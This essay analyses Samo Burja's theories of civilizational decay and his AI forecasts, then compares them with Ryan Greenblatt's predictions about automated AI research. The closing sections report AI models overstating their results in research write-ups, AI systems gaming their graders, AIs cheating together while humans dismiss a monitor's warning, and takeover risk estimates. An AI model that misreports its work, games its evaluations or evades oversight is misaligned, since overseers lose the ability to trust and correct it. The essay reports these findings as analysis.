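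The eastern empire lasted for another nine centuries after the plague arrived. This supports Burja's belief that institutions affect whether a society survives a shock, but it fits poorly with his description of Byzantium as a slow collapse. If a collapse can last most of a millennium, almost any old state could be described as collapsing. To test the claim that healthy societies adapt and decayed ones fall, historians would have to judge a society's health without looking at how it ended. They might measure how quickly its government replaced bad officials or repaired its roads in the century before the shock.

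### Who suffers from a collapse

Luke Kemp, who studies past collapses at the University of Cambridge, agrees with Burja that elites often become parasitic. Burja thinks these elites do harm because they stop doing a useful job, while Kemp objects more to the concentration of power itself. Talking to Nate Hagens on the podcast The Great Simplification (2025), Kemp said that early settlements started fairly equal and became more hierarchical. Many became unstable once inequality was high, and then collapsed. He calls such societies "Goliaths". Noema's *Humanity’s Endgame* describes his view that autocracy and complexity look like strengths but hide weaknesses.

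In his book *Goliath's Curse*, Kemp asks who was worse off when a state fell. Kings and their scribes left most of the written evidence, and they had the most to lose. A farmer who paid rent to a palace might have been glad to see it burn. Kemp cites skeletons suggesting that people became taller and healthier after the Bronze Age collapses. Devereaux thinks internal strain, perhaps from an oppressed peasantry, probably brought down the Greek palaces.

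Height is a useful measure because it reflects childhood nutrition. But survivors can be better fed after a disaster partly because so many others have died and left them more land. The skeletons therefore don't show that the collapse was good for the people who lived through it. The more people rely on a system for food, the more its collapse hurts them, even if the system was unfair. Kemp accepts that Rome's fall hurt many ordinary people, since whole regions had come to depend on distant markets.

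Burja's definition of collapse includes the loss of safety and material wealth, not only of palaces and libraries. But he treats the loss of large institutions as a loss for all of society. In Mycenaean Greece, the institutions that kept records also collected rents, and farmers would have missed the record-keeping much less than scribes did.

### Long history and Göbekli Tepe

All these arguments rest on a small number of collapses. Burja thinks there were many more, because he believes complex societies are much older than historians usually suppose. He uses archaeology and genetics to study the time before writing, an approach he calls "long history". In 2021 he told Greenberg there was a 70 to 80 per cent chance that people have lived in villages, at least occasionally, for many tens of thousands of years.

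His main example is Göbekli Tepe, a site in southeastern Turkey that is about 11,500 years old. Its builders arranged stone pillars, each weighing ten to twenty tons, in walled enclosures. In *Why Civilization Is Older Than We Thought*, Burja (2021) cites an estimate that quarrying and moving the pillars took about 500 people, and asks how anyone fed them. He says the site is too far from the sea for fishing, the land was too dry for large herds of game, and excavators found few animal remains. He concludes that the builders must have farmed or kept livestock, thousands of years earlier than archaeologists had thought.

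The claim about animal remains is mistaken. By 2008 the zoologist Joris Peters had examined more than 100,000 bone fragments from Göbekli Tepe, all from wild animals and mostly from gazelle. Excavators have also found thousands of grinding stones, and the cereals at the site were wild. Hunter-gatherers could have met there for a few weeks and moved a pillar while living on wild food. Burja's own essay describes a similar case, the Calusa of Florida, who built mounds and canals without farming.

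Archaeologists also disagree about what Göbekli Tepe was. Klaus Schmidt, who led the excavation, saw it as a religious centre for hunter-gatherers. His critics argued that some of the buildings had roofs and that people lived there, and other researchers have increasingly accepted both points. Residents would support Burja's case for early villages, but the site is too young to help him much. By the dates he gave Greenberg, it was built after the last ice age ended about 11,700 years ago. It shows that people could build monuments before they farmed, but it isn't evidence that they had settled down tens of thousands of years earlier.

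He bases that on scattered finds and an argument from human nature. At Ohalo II, by the Sea of Galilee, people gathered more than 140 kinds of plant about 23,000 years ago and apparently sowed some cereals. Burja accepts that nobody has found a complex society from that time, but he argues that we should expect settlements wherever we find human skeletons, just as a biologist who finds a beaver's skeleton assumes that beavers built dams. The comparison is weak, because many people with the same anatomy lived as mobile foragers until recent times. Climate is another obstacle. The anthropologists Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Robert Bettinger argued in 2001 that the ice age was too dry, too variable and too low in carbon dioxide for people to depend on farming.

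In *Civilization Before History*, an August 2026 lecture, Burja again argued that forests and fishing supported permanent towns and villages for tens of thousands of years. In the 2021 essay he offered to bet that within twenty years archaeologists would know of a permanent settlement more than 20,000 years old, apparently one with hundreds or thousands of inhabitants. The size matters because Ohalo II is already old enough but consists of only a few brush huts. Even if he wins, archaeologists could tell from a village without written records that its people left, but probably not whether their institutions had decayed first.

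## What Burja expects from AI

Burja thinks modern societies can decay as ancient ones did, so a civilization has to keep functioning long enough to build advanced AI. His view of what building it involves has changed. In 2024 he described AI as an unfinished science that depended on a few gifted researchers. By June 2026 he described it as a huge construction project that could revive heavy industry.

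### 2024: an unfinished science

The earlier view comes from Burja's interview with Nathan Labenz, which The Cognitive Revolution released on 4 September 2024. Live Players released it again two days later as *AI's Impact on Geopolitics* (2024). They discuss what a President Harris should do, so they probably recorded it after Joe Biden left the race on 21 July.

At the time, many AI developers relied on "scaling laws", the observed pattern that a model improves predictably with more data and computing power. Burja told The Cognitive Revolution that results were already departing from this pattern, and that the AI scientists he had interviewed had no consensus. He said the engineers who built supersonic aircraft mostly worked from settled physics, but a large training run was more like an experiment at a particle accelerator. He would therefore bet on the company with the best scientists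 rather than the one with the most chips. He also thought ChatGPT's success had slowed the science, because it helped break up a team at OpenAI that had been free to write papers without having to sell anything.

Burja did not think superintelligence would arrive within five years, by September 2029, and offered to bet on it. He also saw no chance that AI as it then worked would raise economic growth to 5 or 6 per cent. He complained that AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, became incoherent when left running. That complaint is out of date. By September 2026 Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was writing more than 90 per cent of the company's code, according to a securities filing that Infobae reported in October.

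He also criticized American policy on chips. In 2022 the United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China, which Burja called "too little, too late". He thought a ban in 2010 could have kept China from developing such chips, but that the later one worked as a subsidy to Chinese chipmakers, because they had only to beat the weakened chip Nvidia could still sell in China. He wanted the American government to buy American-made chips, which he said cost 50 per cent more to manufacture than Taiwanese ones. He proposed putting the factories in one special zone with few building rules, and warned against spreading them over all fifty states, as NASA does with its work to protect its budget.

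Labenz asked Burja about a plan by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Under the plan, the United States would keep its lead over China, guard its AI companies like military sites, work out how to make superintelligence safe, and then offer China a share of the benefits. Burja said China would never believe the offer, and he doubted that government committees would find the right technical answer on safety. He also objected to the secrecy, arguing that keeping AI from Chinese spies would mean keeping it from American citizens too, and that officials would have to monitor and censor the internet to stop leaks. He preferred an economic rivalry with China, which he expected to last fifty years.

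### 2026: an industrial revolution

Burja's next two interviews on AI seem to have come within days of each other. Nevin Freeman, who runs the cryptocurrency company Reserve, hosted *The AI Boom Is Actually an Industrial Revolution*. He said during the recording that SpaceX would go public the next day, and its shares began trading on 12 June (Gioino, 2026), so he and Burja spoke on about 11 June. Theo Jaffee's interview went online on 12 June. According to a16z's programme notes, Burja argued in that interview too that AI is a "demand shock" for energy, manufacturing and construction.

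Burja's argument starts with the supply chain. AI companies buy processors from Nvidia, which has TSMC make them in Taiwan. TSMC needs machines from the Dutch company ASML, which needs extremely smooth mirrors from Germany. Data centres also need more electricity than local grids can provide, so their owners buy gas turbines, which have to survive repeated heating and cooling. All of this takes cement, steel and people to install the equipment.

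The second step is lower costs. A custom-built sports car is expensive partly because a few buyers pay for all of its development. If the factory made five million of them, each would cost far less. Burja expects the same for precision mirrors and turbines, and thinks other industries could then afford them. He told Freeman that AI probably needs at least a hundred times more computing power, and that building it could "restart the engine of industrial society". He thinks present-day industry could manage the first tenfold increase, but the second might take robots on building sites, fusion power or data centres in orbit.

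Burja accepts that the AI boom will increase natural gas use and carbon emissions at first, but hopes that high demand will make cleaner energy cheap. He finds it odd that campaigners complain about water use instead of emissions, since California's almond growers use far more water than the state's data centres.

This is a clear change from 2024, when he thought people overrated computing power. He still allows that new kinds of program might bring a tenfold or fiftyfold improvement without special hardware, which would make much of the building unnecessary. He has also become more favourable to export controls, at least on machinery. He praised the first Trump administration for blocking ASML's sale of its most advanced machines to China, and said that the United States would otherwise have no lead in AI. He dated the block to 2018, when the American lobbying began, though the Dutch government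 let the export licence lapse in 2019. This is compatible with his earlier view, because a chip-making machine is much harder to replace than a chip. But in 2024 he had suggested that a ban needed to come about eight years earlier than that.

Both men had a financial interest in the argument. Freeman's company was preparing investment products that track the AI supply chain. Burja recommended ASML and the German mirror-maker Carl Zeiss, and said his own investments mostly follow his firm's research.

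### Testing the industrial argument

The demand exists. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon spent about $410 billion on capital investment in 2025, and Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that they would invest $725 billion that year, much of it in data centres. Fortune reported in December 2026 that Goldman Sachs estimates construction work tied to data centres employs 319,000 more people than the earlier trend would suggest.

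There is less evidence for the fall in costs. By 2025, makers of large gas turbines had several years of orders waiting, and prices had gone up. Prices will fall as Burja expects only if manufacturers believe the current boom will last and build more factories. They have reason to be careful, because many American companies ordered gas turbines during a boom around 2000, then cancelled when that boom ended.

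The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, Axios reported in November. Consumer spending contributed as well as AI investment, which makes it hard to see the "undeclared recession" that Burja thought the boom was hiding. Much of the AI hardware comes from abroad. When an American company buys a Taiwanese chip, statisticians count the purchase as investment and then subtract it as an import, so the growth from making the chip is Taiwan's. Output per hour in American businesses was 2.1 per cent higher than a year before, near the bottom of its range over the past two years, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. An industrial revival should eventually raise that figure, but factories take years to build, so one year of data can't show whether a revival has begun.

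Burja's boldest prediction is that the Netherlands might suddenly grow by 10 per cent in a year because of ASML. The company sold about €28 billion of equipment and services in 2024, in an economy of more than €1.1 trillion. Doubling its sales would add at most about 2.5 per cent to Dutch output, and less after subtracting imported parts such as the mirrors. Burja thinks the companies around ASML may be two or three times as large as ASML, but even then the whole group would have to roughly double in a year to add 10 per cent.

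He was more cautious about the financing. He told Freeman that the companies' deals had become very creative, with the same firm acting as customer, lender and investor, and that somebody would make a serious mistake within a year or two. The Bank of England has since given a similar warning. Reuters reported in November 2026 that the Bank had called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and that the largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. Burja had also said that Google was paying for most of its building out of revenue. By October, according to The Next Web, the spending had pushed both Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Meta into negative free cash flow.

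A crash would not necessarily prove him wrong. Many investors in Britain's railway boom of the 1840s lost money, but the country kept the track. AI chips lose their value within a few years, while power stations and turbine factories last for decades. The industrial argument therefore depends partly on how much of the money buys things that would still be useful after a bust.

### What the 30 per cent refers to

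Freeman asked whether people had a good chance of getting through the arrival of AI, or whether it depended on today's founders and institutions. In *The AI Boom Is Actually an Industrial Revolution*, Burja gave about a 30 per cent chance that the present civilization is the one that reaches the singularity. He imagined people thousands of years from now marvelling that early twenty-first-century North Americans burned rocks for fuel and yet built data centres, and saying that they would have had a superintelligence if they had built five times more. The "five times" seems to be part of the story rather than an estimate, since he speaks of a hundredfold increase in the same conversation.

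Neither figure is a probability that AI will cause human extinction, and Burja's estimate of that cannot be calculated from them. In the future he describes, people survive and a later civilization looks back on this one. But he says the 70 per cent also covers devastating accidents and wars, after which people would have to start again, and catastrophic misuse of early AI, which could leave "a completely machine civilization or no civilization at all". He doesn't divide the 70 per cent among these outcomes. The 30 per cent is not a probability that things go well, because a civilization could reach the singularity and then suffer a disaster.

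Burja's main reason is that the forces that ruined earlier civilizations are still at work. He thinks societies have already passed up better futures, such as widespread nuclear power or reusable rockets decades earlier. He also worries about how people now store knowledge. In 1500 a censor could smash the printing presses but would probably miss some copies in private houses. A government with a powerful hacking AI could delete a document from almost every computer on the internet.

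Burja's point about deletion is good, although offline copies would survive. He is wrong that a solar flare could erase the world's hard drives, because the magnetic disturbance from a solar storm is far too weak. A solar storm could damage power grids, though, and a long enough blackout would leave people unable to read their files.

Burja also mentions the "Great Filter", the idea that something usually stops life from developing into a civilization that spreads through space. Astronomers see no sign of such civilizations. Perhaps civilizations destroy themselves before they spread, but as Burja says, life or intelligence may be rare. We can't tell which from the lack of signs, so it gives little support to a figure as specific as 70 per cent.

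He offers no calculation and gave Freeman no timetable, though in 2024 he mentioned 20 and 200 years as possibilities. The timetable matters because the kind of decline he emphasizes, like Rome's, takes centuries. If superintelligence is only a few years away, gradual decay has little time to prevent it, and most of the 70 per cent would have to come from war, misuse or some other sudden disaster. His estimate is much easier to defend if superintelligence is a century away.

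When Freeman asked whether people should plan for the better futures anyway, Burja agreed, because investments and scientific work yield results in those futures. That may suit an investor, but a society that takes the 70 per cent seriously should also spend money preparing for the worse futures, for example by keeping printed manuals and training people to repair things without the internet.

### Control, misuse, war and regulation

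Burja says more about people who control AI than about AI that escapes control. In 2026 he worried that someone who believed they were "making a god" would not stay sane. He thinks competition makes this less dangerous, because researchers move between companies and secrets soon spread. He also thinks ordinary people benefit from AI's need for vast amounts of hardware. TSMC has some power over Nvidia, Nvidia has power over Anthropic, and the American government has power over ASML, so no company can do everything alone. But suppliers can restrain a company only while it needs them, and Burja recognises that this protection would weaken if better programs made new hardware unnecessary.

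Burja admires Anthropic but distrusts its reasoning that good people should build AI before bad people do, since everyone thinks they are the good people.

Burja came closest to describing a rebellious AI when he discussed weapons in the 2024 interview. He argued that military developers would put safety second and train AI to win contests in which one side must lose, and that an agent trained this way might decide humanity was its enemy. He also warned that rivals exaggerate each other's progress, as the scientists at Los Alamos did with Germany's nuclear programme. In the 2026 interview, he worried that an attacker might use AI in war to destroy something a modern society can't do without. Neither interview includes an estimate of the probability that AI will escape human control or a technical method for preventing it.

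Besides mass deletion and cyberattacks, Burja briefly acknowledged the fear that AI could be misused for bioterrorism. He mentioned it while discussing Anthropic's decision to limit what AI researchers could do with its Fable model. He said he could see the case for such limits but did not say whether he supported them.

Burja's views on regulation are mostly about industry. He wants fewer rules for chip factories, and in 2024 he proposed a public agency for AI research. Effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do the most good and often worries about AI, would hold no more than half the agency's posts. Labenz asked him how countries might jointly contain a dangerous technology, but this was one of several closing questions, and Burja answered only the one about his own use of AI. Freeman mentioned Anthropic's call for a federal law with mandatory safety tests, but Burja did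 not say whether he favoured such a law.

### Could automated research outrun decline?

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, expects events to move much faster. In his interview with Patel, *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*, which the Dwarkesh Podcast released on 11 August 2026, he makes the case for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. His median forecast is that AI will fully automate this research in about 2030 or 2031 and outperform people at every job by around 2033. Even if Greenblatt is right, Burja could still win his 2024 bet.

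Greenblatt thinks AI research is unusually easy to teach to AI because a computer can check many of the results. A developer can ask a model to train a small AI to a given standard in less time, measure whether it succeeded, and reward success. Partial progress is also measurable, which is often not true in mathematics, and separate improvements usually add up. Once AI matches the best human researchers, he expects four or five years of progress in one year.

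Companies could not build enough new chips in that time, so better methods would have to make up the difference. Greenblatt estimates that a developer with only the computing power used for GPT-3 in 2020 could now train a model somewhat better than GPT-4, which came out in 2023. He thinks five years of overall progress would require about eight years' worth of improvements in methods. This supports what Burja said in 2024 about AI becoming more efficient, but it fits less well with his later argument that a larger industry makes superintelligence possible. In Greenblatt's account, very capable AI comes first and then designs the robots and chip factories for an "industrial explosion".

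Patel mainly objected that AI has improved partly because companies paid human experts for examples and exercises. Greenblatt replied that AI companies spend perhaps ten or twenty times as much on computing as on data. Patel pointed out that oil accounts for only about 1.5 per cent of economic output, yet the economy would stop without it. That is a strong reply, because a cheap input can still be essential. Greenblatt's better argument was that AI now creates many of the exercises itself.

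Patel also doubted that practice on small, checkable tasks would teach an AI to run a company or persuade a president. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Ryan Greenblatt*, a commentary that mostly agrees with Greenblatt, attributes to Patel the belief that AI learns a skill only from examples of that skill, and rejects that belief even for today's models. By the end of the interview, Patel was more inclined to expect a significant acceleration but was still unsure about five years of progress in one.

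AI already does a good deal of this work. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's research and development in August 2026 under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. AI does worse on original problems. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

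Automated research could escape one of the limits Burja stresses, the loss of skill when a generation of staff retires. A company can copy a trained model thousands of times, and the model doesn't retire. But models can also pass on traits that nobody intended. Greenblatt told the Dwarkesh Podcast that Google DeepMind found its models constantly lamenting their failures. The trait came from training data produced by earlier models, and it remained even after the developers removed every example that looked depressed. This hidden trait resembles the impurity in FOGBANK.

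A more serious problem is that AI systems learn to satisfy whatever grades them, much as candidates for the Chinese civil service did. Greenblatt describes a future in which large teams of AIs cheat together. A separate AI reports them, but the human staff can't follow the evidence and dismiss the warning. He puts the chance of an AI takeover by 2040 at 35 to 40 per cent. That figure isn't comparable with Burja's 70 per cent, partly because Burja includes futures in which nobody ever builds a superintelligence.

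Speed would protect AI research from a slow decline, but not from a war over Taiwan or a financial crash in the next few years. People could also stop understanding the work while the models were still improving, and speed would give them less time to notice.
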